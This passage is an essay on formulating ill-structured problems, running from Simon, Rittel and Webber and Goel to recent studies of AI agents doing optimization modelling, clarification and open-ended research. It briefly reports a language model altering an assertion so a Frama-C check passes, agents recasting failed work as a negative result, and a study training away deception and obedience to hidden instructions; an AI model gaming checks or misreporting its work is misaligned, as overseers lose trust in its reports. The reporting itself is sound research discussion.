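and the heating must supply at least that much, plus whatever escapes through the roof and windows. A program could check any proposed heating system against this figure, although nobody had mentioned it when the client asked for a house.

Simon's diagram of the process centres on the "immediate problem space", which holds the architect's current goals, constraints and specifications, and her ways of generating alternatives. A problem solver works on whatever is in this space. A second mechanism recognises familiar features there, or in drawings and models, and retrieves related information from long-term memory or the outside world. This information changes the problem space, and the problem solver continues from there. The two processes alternate because the solver can use only a little information at a time, so nearly everything the architect knows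 is irrelevant at any given moment.

At each moment, Simon's architect therefore has a fairly well-structured problem, though the design as a whole remains ill structured. Simon saw no need for a new kind of mental process to explain this. The architect needs a problem solver like those already in use, a very large memory, and a way to retrieve the right parts of it.

He also admitted that an architect who works on one part at a time may neglect how the parts affect each other, and that a late decision can undo an earlier one after she has forgotten the reasons for it. The finished design may then meet every requirement she thinks of when she tests it but violate some that it met months before. She may never notice, and there may be other requirements she never thought of.

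Suppose the client asks for a ground-floor bedroom in which her father can turn his wheelchair. The architect draws one, then widens the garage by taking two feet from the bedroom next to it. The garage, heating and stairs all pass their checks, but the client's father can no longer turn his wheelchair in the bedroom.

According to Simon, training protects architects from some of these mistakes. They learn to divide a house into parts that affect each other as little as possible, and to settle early the decisions that constrain every part. Programmers protect themselves more mechanically, by keeping every old test and running them all after each change, as SWE-bench does to check the rest of a program. A written requirement that the bedroom contain a clear circle five feet across would have exposed the problem with the garage, but keeping old tests doesn't help with a requirement that nobody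 wrote down.

### Designing a battleship

To show that his account was realistic, Simon quoted Sir Oswyn Murray's 1923 description of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord and an assistant stated in general terms what speed, range, weapons and armour they wanted. The Director of Naval Construction then sketched several possible ships and estimated the size and cost of each. Once the Sea Lords agreed on a general plan, the naval constructors drew the approximate shape of the hull.

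Other departments then joined in turn. The Engineer-in-Chief helped to place the engines, shafts and funnels, and the Director of Naval Ordnance helped to place the guns and magazines. Specialists in torpedoes, electrical equipment, boats and anchors, wireless and navigation joined later. Each expert brought requirements that nobody had considered until that stage, just as an architect recalls new requirements from memory while designing.

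When the drawings were nearly complete, the requirements generally turned out to overlap, and the ship couldn't satisfy them all within the limits set. The departments met, agreed on the compromises that would harm the ship least, and sent the design to the Board for approval. About fourteen departments helped settle the final details.

Simon observed that each group of experts had a fairly well-structured task, while the whole process had none of his six marks of a well-structured problem. He also noted that the Admiralty took more care than his architect not to forget earlier requirements. A gunnery officer would presumably object if someone moved a boiler into his magazine, whereas an architect working alone has to remember each requirement herself.

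The Board's approval also ended the process. No calculation showed that the compromise between armour and speed was correct, so the Admiralty relied on a body with the authority to accept it.

### Wicked problems

Rittel and Webber, who worked on design and planning at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that experts could settle questions of social policy like this. They called such problems "wicked", in the sense of a vicious circle or a tricky leprechaun rather than of moral evil. Their "tame" problems include solving an equation, analysing a chemical compound and forcing checkmate in five moves. (This last example is compatible with Simon's view of chess, since a forced mate is a far smaller problem than a whole game.)

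One of Rittel and Webber's policy examples is crime in the streets. A city might blame it on too few police, too many police, inadequate laws, too many guns or a lack of opportunity. Each explanation suggests a remedy, so a planner who has chosen an explanation has already chosen much of the solution. Rittel and Webber therefore say that a wicked problem like this one has no definitive formulation. To list all the information that might be relevant, the planner would first have to think of every possible solution.

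A wicked problem also has no stopping rule. Someone solving an equation knows when she has finished, but a planner can always look for a better policy, and stops when she runs out of time, money or patience. People judge her proposals as better or worse, not true or false, according to their interests and values, and many of them have an equal right to judge.

Suppose a city decides that it has too few police and hires more. Over the next few years arrests rise, and so do offences, though slightly more slowly than the economy grows. Opponents can point to the rise in offences, while supporters can point to the arrests or say that crime would have risen even more without the extra officers, that an unusual number of criminals moved in, or that it is too early to tell. Rittel and Webber conclude that no crucial test can settle whether the city's explanation, too few police, was right.

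Waiting longer may not help, because a policy goes on having effects for years and later harm can outweigh early benefits. This is what Rittel and Webber mean when they say that a wicked problem has no immediate and no ultimate test. They also call each attempt a "one-shot operation", because the city can't try policies freely until one works. A freeway is hard to correct once it is built, and an experimental curriculum affects its pupils into adult life.

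One proposed way to reduce crime is to repeal the laws that make certain acts criminal. If a city's specification were "fewer crimes next year", legalising car theft would satisfy it, just as an empty list satisfies a sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order. Most residents would see at once that this wasn't what they wanted, but they would find it much harder to agree on a better specification.

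These properties overlap, since a problem without a definitive formulation is unlikely to have a definitive test. Nautilus Institute's *Ten Criteria for Wicked Problems* rejects a proposal to condense Rittel and Webber's full list of ten into four or five, arguing that the ten record more or less separate frustrations the two men had met in planning.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Rittel and Webber agree with Simon more than their conclusions suggest. They reject the textbook sequence in which a planner understands the problem, gathers information and then works out a solution. They want planning to be an argument in which pictures of the problem and the solution emerge together. Simon's architect also starts solving her problem before she has finished formulating it. Rittel and Webber add that in a mathematical search for the best plan, the wicked part is setting the constraints and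 choosing what to measure, which is close to Simon's concession about the effort of structuring a problem.

They differ mainly because they address different questions. Simon asks whether a machine would need some unknown kind of process to work on ill-structured problems, and his example of an architect gives good reason to think it wouldn't. But a process can formulate a problem badly. If the architect has spent thirty years designing suburban houses, her memory will supply suburban requirements, and she may give a family of travelling musicians a double garage but no rehearsal space. Simon says that people tend to fit new information into the patterns they already have, which favours existing formulations.

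Murray's account has the same limit, because it begins after somebody has decided to build a battleship. Fourteen departments could check the guns, engines and anchors without anyone asking whether the navy would do better with submarines.

Rittel and Webber overstate how little evidence can do to show whether a formulation is right. They call the choice between explanations "arbitrary in the logical sense", but their list of explanations for crime includes abnormalities of the skull, which evidence can rule out. A city could also test whether more police reduce burglary by assigning extra officers to districts chosen at random. If it announced beforehand which figures it would compare, and when, its officials would find it harder to explain away a disappointing result. But the trial couldn't show how much police harassment a given fall in burglary is worth, and residents who agree about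 every figure may disagree about that.

Rittel and Webber's argument is about government planning, and it rests largely on people holding different values and on effects that can't be undone. Other open-ended work may have some of the properties they describe but not the rest. The table compares their example of street crime with Simon's of designing a house and Reitman's of composing a fugue.

| Property | Writing a fugue | Designing a private house | Reducing street crime |
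|---|---|---|---|
| No definitive formulation | Yes | Yes, at the start | Yes |
| No stopping rule | Yes | Partly, since the client can accept a design | Yes |
| Better or worse, not true or false | Mostly, though a piece can fail to be a fugue | Mostly, though stairs can break the building code | Yes |
| No ultimate test | Yes, since tastes change | Partly, since a few years of living there reveal most faults | Yes |
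| Each attempt counts | No, the composer can revise | On paper no, once built yes | Usually |
| Many people have an equal right to judge | No, if he writes for himself | Mainly the household | Yes |

A composer has no test for a correct fugue, but he can write ten versions and discard nine. An architect's client can reject a drawing and ask for another. Neither the composer nor the architect has to find a result that thousands of people with different values will accept. So Rittel and Webber's main arguments hardly apply to their work, even though it is open-ended.

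The arguments apply most strongly when many people have a claim on the result and nobody can easily try out a solution first. This is true of much public policy and some private matters, but not of every public problem. A town can change its library's opening hours for a month, count the visitors, ask people what they thought, and change the hours back. A eulogy is a private matter, but the speaker delivers it only once, and the dead man's widow and brother may want to hear different things.

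### Designers and puzzle solvers compared

Simon held that no real boundary separates well-structured from ill-structured problems. Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, tested this claim by comparing people designing something with people solving a puzzle.

The puzzle was to replace each letter with a digit so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, given that D is 5. The answer, 526485 + 197485 = 723970, takes a few seconds to check. Newell and Simon had published records of two undergraduates thinking aloud as they worked on the puzzle. Goel compared the undergraduates with three professionals, who also thought aloud, for two to three hours each. An architect designed an automated post office for the Berkeley campus, a mechanical engineer designed a machine for it, and an instructional designer planned a package to teach lay people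 a computer system. The experimenter played the client and answered their questions.

Goel then split the designers' talk into statements averaging about eight seconds, classified them, and applied a modified version of the scheme to the puzzle records. Open deduction produced 41 percent of the statements in the puzzle records and 1.3 percent in the design records. The designers mostly recalled something and adapted it. They also decided for themselves when a part was good enough, based on their experience, professional standards and what they thought the client expected, whereas the puzzle came with its own test.

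Goel traces these differences to the constraints. A chess player who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess, but an architect who persuades a client to renovate his old house instead of building a new one is still doing her job. The designers Goel studied sometimes tried to change the problem to one that better suited their knowledge. Xu and colleagues rightly excluded answers in which a language model had altered an assertion before Frama-C checked it. A designer who openly proposes a similar change may be giving good advice, provided the client can refuse.

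The designers also considered relatively few of the possible connections between parts. The architect divided the post office into 34 parts, such as the roof, the doors and the flow of traffic, which allows 34 × 33 = 1,122 connections, counting each direction separately. He made 83 of them, or 7.4 percent. One of the puzzle solvers worked with six columns and made 6 of 30 possible connections, or 20 percent. Goel explains that a puzzle solver must respect every logical connection, while a designer can choose which ones to consider.

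That freedom makes large designs manageable, but it is also where the weakness Simon admitted would cause problems. Most of the other 1,039 connections were probably safe to ignore. The colour of the doors, for example, rarely affects the drains. We can't tell from Goel's figures whether the architect missed any connections that mattered.

Goel's comparison is small, and the two groups differed in more than their tasks. The designers were experts in their own fields, while the puzzle solvers were students with little specialised knowledge. A mathematician looking for a new proof might recall and adapt old ideas much as the designers did, even though her result has an exact test. Goel also concedes that the two kinds of work are hard to tell apart from the individual steps alone. The differences appear at a more general level, in how people divide the problem, return to earlier parts and decide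 to stop. Simon could accept all this, since his main claim was about the basic processes.

Reed (2015), who had worked with Simon in the 1970s, reviewed four decades of later research in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* and largely agreed with him. Reed compared puzzles, problems that need a sudden insight, classroom exercises and design, and concluded that the same principles apply to all of them, but in different ways as problems become less structured.

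One way to make a vague problem checkable is to set intermediate goals. People solving the river puzzle with five missionaries and five cannibals needed about 30 moves on average, but only 20 when researchers gave them a suitable halfway position to aim for. Labelling an intermediate step also helped students apply a probability method to new exercises. Designers divide their work into smaller goals too, but they have to choose the division themselves. When they return to a part they had left, they usually build on their earlier work, whereas a puzzle solver who backs out of a dead end has learned little except that the route fails.

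Reed also describes puzzles that are hard because people don't know what the rules allow. In one, matches spell out the false equation III = III + III, and the task is to make it true by moving a single match. Turning the plus sign into a second equals sign solves it, giving III = III = III. People found this very hard until the researchers told them that an equation could have two equals signs. They then solved such puzzles as easily as the others. Reed counts the puzzle as ill structured because it is unclear at first whether the answer is legal.

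The researchers could remove the doubt in one sentence because everyone accepted their right to set the rules. An architect can often do the same by asking her client, if he knows what he wants. In a dispute over policing, the residents would first have to agree on whom to ask.

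## Can AI systems formulate problems, and can a formulation be checked?

AI systems now do some of the work that Simon's architect did with her client. They turn a manager's description of a problem into mathematics, ask users what they meant, invent their own training problems and choose hypotheses for research. To judge how well they do this, we need to check their formulations, and there are at least four ways to do so.

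Suppose a fifth of a clinic's patients miss their appointments. The manager formulates the problem as predicting who won't turn up, so the clinic can book a second patient into the same slot. The table shows what each test of this formulation would involve.

| Test | At the clinic | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is consistent and solvable | Check that past records predict absences | Hours of computing | Whether anyone needs the predictions |
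| Its solution meets the original need | Double-book for three months and count the doctors' idle hours | A trial, and some crowded waiting rooms | The needs of people nobody asked, such as patients who wait an hour because both turned up |
| Experts judge it worthwhile | Ask doctors and managers from other clinics | A few hours of expert time | Mistakes and fashions that the experts share |
| Later events bear it out | See after five years whether patients are healthier | Years | What would have happened under another formulation |

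The clinic could predict absences accurately, keep its doctors busy, and still have chosen a poor problem. If patients miss appointments because they can never get through on the cancellation line, the clinic would do better to ask how to make cancelling easier. An expert who had seen this elsewhere might point it out in minutes.

But experts often disagree about what is worthwhile. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). A panel that judges only a formulation has less to go on than those reviewers, who had finished papers.

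### Five years after art school

In the 1960s the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied whether people who put more effort into formulating a problem do better later. Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* describes how 31 art students each had an hour to draw a still life. They chose from the same 27 objects and arranged them as they liked. The instructions didn't specify what would make a good drawing.

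About half the students chose their objects quickly and spent the rest of the hour developing their first idea. The others kept handling and rearranging objects, erasing and starting again, some for as long as 50 minutes. According to Kovar (1983), in *The Relationship of Perceptual-Cognitive, Affective and Bio-Social Factors to Artistic Success*, the researchers measured this difference by how many objects a student handled, how the student interacted with them, and how unusual the chosen objects were.

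Art experts rated the drawings of students who had explored more as more original. The researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation and asked about gallery shows, dealers, sales and museums. (Another account, *Problem finding in art*, reports that they traced all 31.) The students who had explored most were far more successful. Eight of the 11 who had explored least had left art altogether.

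This is good evidence that effort spent on formulation goes with later success, but weaker evidence that it causes success. A student with rich parents might feel free to experiment for 50 minutes and also be able to afford five years of selling very little. The study also followed people rather than formulations, so nobody checked whether a particular arrangement of grapes and gearshift was a good problem to set. And success in galleries depends partly on the taste of dealers and critics, so it isn't fully independent of expert opinion.

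Kovar adds that the setting was artificial, so the students might have worked very differently in their own studios. According to *Problem finding in art*, a 1985 study of middle-school writers found a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that the result was a fluke. But the study of artists took more than five years to produce 27 results, and training an AI system on such results would require thousands.

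### Turning a description into a model

Formulation is easiest to check when most of it is already formal. Businesses often want the best plan within certain limits, and programs called solvers can find it once someone has written the problem as mathematics. Writing it this way requires choosing variables (what the business can decide), an objective (what it wants more or less of) and constraints (the limits it must respect). *OPT-Engine* (2026) describes a common approach in which a language model writes the mathematics and a solver does the calculation.

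Suppose a baker earns £2 on a loaf and £5 on a cake. A loaf takes 5 minutes of oven time and 4 minutes of work, and a cake takes 15 and 8. She has 600 minutes of oven time and 400 minutes of work, and she has promised a school at least 30 loaves. With x loaves and y cakes, the problem is to maximise

2x + 5y

subject to 5x + 15y ≤ 600, 4x + 8y ≤ 400, x ≥ 30 and y ≥ 0.

The best plan is 60 loaves and 20 cakes, for a profit of £220.

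Now suppose the language model omits the school's order and requires only that x not be negative. The solver returns the same plan, because 60 loaves happen to be enough for the school, so comparing the result with a stored answer won't reveal the error. But if the profit on a cake later rises to £7, the faulty formulation gives a plan of 40 cakes and no bread, for £280. With the school's order included, the best plan is 30 of each, for £270.

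A solver can test for consistency by detecting contradictory constraints, but it can't detect a missing one. To find a missing constraint, someone has to compare the model with what the baker needs, preferably for more than one set of prices.

*NLData2Opt* (2026) tests a harder version of this task, in which the language model must also derive the numbers in the mathematical formulation from a dataset that includes irrelevant data. The benchmark adapts problems from two existing collections, one drawn from textbooks and lecture notes and the other made up of school and undergraduate problems. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the stronger models scored no higher than 0.77 for correctness on any of the nine kinds of task, and smaller models failed to produce code that ran.

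Scores vary widely with the kind of problem. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports best scores of 97.3 percent on a set of simple problems, 57 percent on the 100 industrial problems in IndustryOR, and 31.1 percent on a set of retail problems with many interacting constraints. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026) reports that AI models specially trained for this work scored at most 5.5 percent on 223 real industrial optimization models with between a thousand and a million variables.

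Many of the answer keys are also faulty. The survey reports errors in 15 to 54 percent of answers, depending on the benchmark. An error in the key can also cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, as happened in FrontierMath, so the survey's conclusion that the scores are upper bounds doesn't follow. IndustryOR has the highest error rate. If 54 of its 100 stored answers are wrong, a system that scores 57 must have matched at least 11 wrong ones.

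All these tasks start from a description that already contains most of the formulation. For example, somebody has already decided that the baker wants to maximise profit. If she would give up £40 a week to have Sundays free, she has to say so, or someone has to ask her.

### Noticing what a request leaves out

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users, who leave some requirements unstated. These omissions are most common when the user wants information. On such tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 11.8 percent. No other model asked more than 5 percent of the time.

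The models often asked poor questions. Of their 609 questions, 24 percent were about something the user had left out, 53 percent were about something the user had already stated, and 23 percent were unrelated to any requirement.

It is hard to tell from this benchmark how much asking questions helps, because another AI system played the user and often made things up. It added details that weren't in the task in 78 percent of its answers and contradicted the task in 9 percent. Four models did better on the same task when they asked a question than when they didn't, and five did worse.

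*iPrefBench* (2026) distinguishes between what an agent could work out from a user's history and what only the user knows. An assistant that has ordered someone's lunch fifty times shouldn't need to ask whether she eats meat, but it can't know whom she is meeting today unless it asks. By default, even the best agent obtained just 44.3 percent of the information available only by asking.

Training seems to help a good deal. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask a question when the answer is likely to be useful. The trained agent asked a question in response to 85.6 percent of vague instructions. An agent that always asked would score 100 percent on that measure, so the researchers also tested whether the trained agent could tell when a question was needed. It judged this correctly for 83.95 percent of instructions, counting both vague and complete ones.

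Bercovich objected to benchmark tasks that designers make hard by deleting a sentence. A clarification benchmark can also withhold information, but it lets the agent ask for it, which makes it a fairer test of a useful skill. That skill is still easier than the architect's. The benchmark's designer knows exactly what is missing, so a program can check whether a question asks about it. An architect's client may have no such list in mind. If the architect asks whether the client's father will ever need to live with him, the question may be valuable because the client had never thought about it, but a benchmark with a fixed list would count it as irrelevant.

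### Systems that set their own problems

An AI system can also invent problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model in two roles, as a proposer that writes programming puzzles and a solver that attempts them.

Each puzzle involves a program, an input and the resulting output, one of which the solver has to supply. Suppose the program reverses a word and removes the vowels, so that "garden" becomes "ndrg". The solver may have to predict the output from the program and "garden", use the program to find a word that produces "ndrg", or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. A computer runs each proposed program to make sure it works, then uses it to check the solver's answer.

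The proposer needs a reward too. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, its reward is

1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1.

The reward is 0.75 for a puzzle that the solver gets right in 2 of 8 attempts, and 0.125 for one that it gets right in 7 of 8. The reward is zero for a puzzle that it always or never solves, for the same reason that GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical rewards.

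Zhao and colleagues say that this favours tasks of moderate difficulty, which looks wrong at first, since 1 success in 8 earns more than 4. But a very hard puzzle will usually defeat all eight attempts and earn nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

This is highest, at about 0.65, when p is about 26 percent. So with eight attempts, the proposer does best by setting puzzles that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

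Training only on puzzles about code raised a small base model's average mathematics score by 10.9 points, and that of a version specialised in programming by 15.2. On mathematics and programming combined, the trained models scored an average of 1.8 points higher than earlier models that had practised on problems chosen by people. The name "Absolute Zero" refers to the absence of such problems. The base models had still learned from human writing, and the researchers had chosen the programming language, the three kinds of puzzle and the reward.

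The proposer's reward measures how hard a task is for one solver at one moment, not whether the task is worth solving. The proposer might earn 0.75 for a program that shuffles letters by forty arbitrary rules, but nothing for one that checks whether two medicines are dangerous together if the solver always predicted its output correctly. That is fine for producing exercises, because nobody needs the answers, as with a pupil's long-division homework. But a research institute that chose its projects this way would spend its budget on whatever its staff found hard, whether or not the results were useful.

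People can rate invented problems for other qualities. Chu, Hu and Ullman (2024), in *The Task Task*, asked people and GPT-4 to devise challenges for a game show. Members of the public gave both sets similar scores for creativity, originality, fun and difficulty. A game show mostly needs its challenges to entertain viewers, so public ratings are close to the right test for them, but a research question also has to lead to new findings.

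### Research ideas before and after the work

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well experts can predict whether an idea will lead to good research. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas for language-model research and scored those from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than those from other experts. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas, 24 from the AI system and 19 from people, to researchers who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out. Other experts reviewed the resulting papers and code without knowing where each idea had come from.

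| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI system's ideas fell significantly further than the human ideas on all four measures. They ended up with lower scores too, but with only 43 projects that difference could be chance. If each of the 181 reviews is counted as a separate result, the human ideas are significantly ahead on everything except novelty. But four or five reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence, so the comparison by project is safer.

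Much of the fall seems to come from reviewers having more information once the work was done. Beforehand, they often assumed that a method would succeed. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if experiments showed a significant improvement. Afterwards they had the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that hardly anyone had mentioned before. The researchers who carried out the ideas had to adjust some experiments, for instance by replacing expensive human evaluation with automatic scoring in six of the AI system's projects. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

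Scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI system's ideas, the excitement scores had a moderate negative correlation, so proposals rated more exciting tended to lead to papers rated less exciting. An expert's opinion of an untried idea is therefore a poor predictor of how it will turn out, at least for this study's small projects on prompting methods.

Running and reviewing the 43 projects cost about $120,000 at the rates Si and colleagues paid, not counting computing. Carrying out an idea also tests the person who does it, as *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out, so a good idea may fail because it was carried out badly.

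Later studies are consistent with this result but don't repeat the experiment. *IdeaScientist* cites Si and colleagues' work and three studies from 2026 for the finding that more novel ideas may be less feasible. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares what AI agents propose and cite with what human researchers chose. On average, the agents reached about 26 percent of the human level in matching citations and 18 percent in matching ideas. More capable models didn't match people better, and the model that matched the most human ideas received the lowest ratings. Agreement with researchers is a doubtful measure of an idea's worth, because a proposal that matches nothing may be a bad idea or one that nobody else has had.

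### Agents with a question but no score

Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents carry out whole research projects on the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions. The papers had not yet been published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question concerned the "personas" that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a certain kind of prediction model has been given. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and separate credit for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

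They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the choices of method "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents handled the engineering well enough that it doesn't explain their failure. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. They needed human help with the software only for one bug in the program that ran them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The reviewers also found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, so the hypotheses don't explain the failure either.

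The agents failed to revise the problem well as results came in. They tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, gave them up too soon and settled for something less interesting. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. The other agent had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then changed its goal and wrote a paper arguing that the detector couldn't exist, rather than looking for a seventh approach.

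The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, including one that was part of their own set-up. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

The agents resembled the art students who spent the hour developing their first idea, although the agents started with several ideas. The result also fits Simon's description of design, in which people keep reformulating a problem while they solve it. The agents made poor decisions about what evidence would answer a question and when to start again. The experiment didn't test the larger decision of what to study, because the human researchers had supplied the initial questions.

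Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result instead of admitting that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have appeared since.

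### Agents with a score to raise

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better at research when people had fixed the measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception, flattering agreement with users, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them and sharing results.

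The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result a method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 0.6, but the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore couldn't score well while neglecting a benchmark.

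For all ten behaviours, the agents found methods that significantly reduced the problem without much loss of general ability, though the models still misbehaved some of the time. The best methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and they worked on larger models.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven: the people couldn't see their results and try again, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

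So the agents needed people to choose the measures, but not to suggest methods. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Working on several different benchmarks, which people had selected, produced a real change in behaviour. A new or rare kind of failure may have no benchmark, and Chen and colleagues write that the agents would then "have nothing to hill-climb against."

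A score also lets an agent see at once when a new method does worse than the current best, so it can abandon that method and try another. Kirgis and colleagues' agents received criticism instead, and had to decide whether to add another caveat or start over. The two studies differ in many other ways, including the software and the time each experiment took, so this can't be the whole explanation.

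AI companies describe a similar division of labour. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company added that "people still set our research priorities."

### Will formulation improve like other skills?

There are good reasons to expect AI systems to get better at formulating problems. CLEAT's agent learned when to ask questions, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents already began with hypotheses that specialists took seriously. If Simon was right that design needs no special mental process, AI systems don't need a separate faculty to formulate problems.

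Developers may also be able to create the feedback that formulation now lacks. Si and colleagues suggest training a model on past papers with known results to predict which ideas will work, then rewarding a system for ideas that the model rates highly. Where experiments are quick, the actual results could be the reward. Suppose training requires eight attempts at each of 5,000 questions, or 40,000 results. Producing them would take about 4 million hours of skilled work if each took 103 hours, as in Si and colleagues' study. If each instead took half an hour of computing, the limit that Chen and colleagues set for training a model, the total would be 20,000 hours on one processor, which a large company can easily afford.

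The opposing argument is that the available rewards measure the wrong thing. If a system learns from experts' opinions of untried ideas, it will learn to propose ideas that sound exciting, and Si and colleagues found that these often disappoint. A model that predicts results would, like judges of open-ended work, have biases that training could exploit. AI reviewers might do better, since they correctly rejected both drafts in Kirgis and colleagues' study. But both drafts were bad, so it is unknown whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one.

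*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems detect. A badly chosen question is easy to miss because the work that follows can be careful and its results true. If supervisors approve that work, training on their approval will encourage more questions of the same kind.

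People learn to formulate problems without plentiful reward, so its absence doesn't prove that AI systems can't. An architect may see only a few dozen of her houses built. She learns slowly from those, and also from clients' complaints, teachers and other people's mistakes. An AI system could in principle learn from the records of thousands of architects, although such records seldom describe the formulations that people considered and dropped.

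Progress will probably be fastest where a formulation leads within hours to a result that a computer can measure, as in much of AI research. The clinic is a harder case. A system that studied many clinics might learn that repairing the cancellation line works better than double-booking, but only if the clinics had recorded how their patients fared. If they had recorded only the doctors' idle hours, double-booking would look better.

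## Does verification extend to activities that are lived rather than completed?

However the clinic formulates its problem, it can eventually find out whether its patients are healthier. But a string quartet that meets every week for pleasure may never give a concert, and its members would be puzzled if someone asked when they expected to finish. Friends would be puzzled if asked the same about their friendship. Parents do hope their child will become an adult who can look after herself, but few would skip the years of raising her to get there.

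### Making and doing

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that some ends are activities and others are products separate from the activities that produce them. Shipbuilding aims at a ship, and medicine aims at health. In a later part, *The Intellectual Virtues*, he uses building as his example of making and says that making and doing are different.

Aristotle's *Metaphysics* gives a test for whether an activity is complete. Someone who is looking at a view has already seen it, but someone who is building a house hasn't yet built it. C. D. C. Reeve, who translated the work, explains that Aristotle thought of building as incomplete because it isn't itself an end. By Aristotle's test, friendship is complete at every moment. Two friends out for a walk are already doing what friends do, so their friendship isn't left unfinished if rain cuts the walk short.

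An inspector can check a house once it is built, but a walk leaves nothing to inspect. Friendship, like the wicked problems of public policy, has no stopping rule, meaning that no criterion marks it as finished. Many activities are partly lived and partly completed. If a string quartet recorded a piece it was playing, for example, a sound engineer could measure whether the cello was flat.

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre drew a related distinction between the internal and external goods of a practice, which he defined as a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with its own standards of excellence. People gain internal goods by trying to meet those standards, and can't get them in other ways. They may also gain external goods, such as money and prestige, which they could get by doing something else.

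MacIntyre's example is a child who agrees to play chess because an adult offers candy, with more candy for winning. While the child wants only the candy, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. Once he enjoys what chess itself offers, such as planning an attack that works, MacIntyre writes that he would defeat himself by cheating, because it would spoil the thing he wants.

A practice such as chess can contain a well-posed task, because there is an exact test of who won. The test doesn't show whether the game was worth playing, and a player may remember a narrow defeat as the best game of her life. People can also take part in the same activity in different ways. *Moral education at work* argues that someone who works only for the pay isn't engaged in a practice, however complex the job is.

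Philosophers and social scientists have given three separate arguments that an attempt to write a specification for being a good friend or parent would fail.

### Wittgenstein on following a rule

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a teacher training a pupil to continue number series. The pupil learns to add 2 and does every exercise up to 1000 correctly. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and believes he is doing the same as before. The teacher could add a rule that "add 2" means the same after 1000 as it did earlier, but the pupil could misapply that rule too.

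The argument assumes that any rule, together with a finite number of examples, fits more than one way of continuing, and that any further rule explaining how to apply it does too. If so, a written rule can't by itself settle what counts as following it. Wittgenstein thought that training and shared custom settle it, because people who have learned to count continue in the same way without consulting another rule.

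Suppose a specification for friendship includes the rule "Be honest with your friends", and a friend asks what you think of her wedding dress an hour before the ceremony. You can't tell from the rule whether you have to give your opinion of the sleeves. You would also have to interpret an exception for weddings, for instance if the dress had a large stain on the back.

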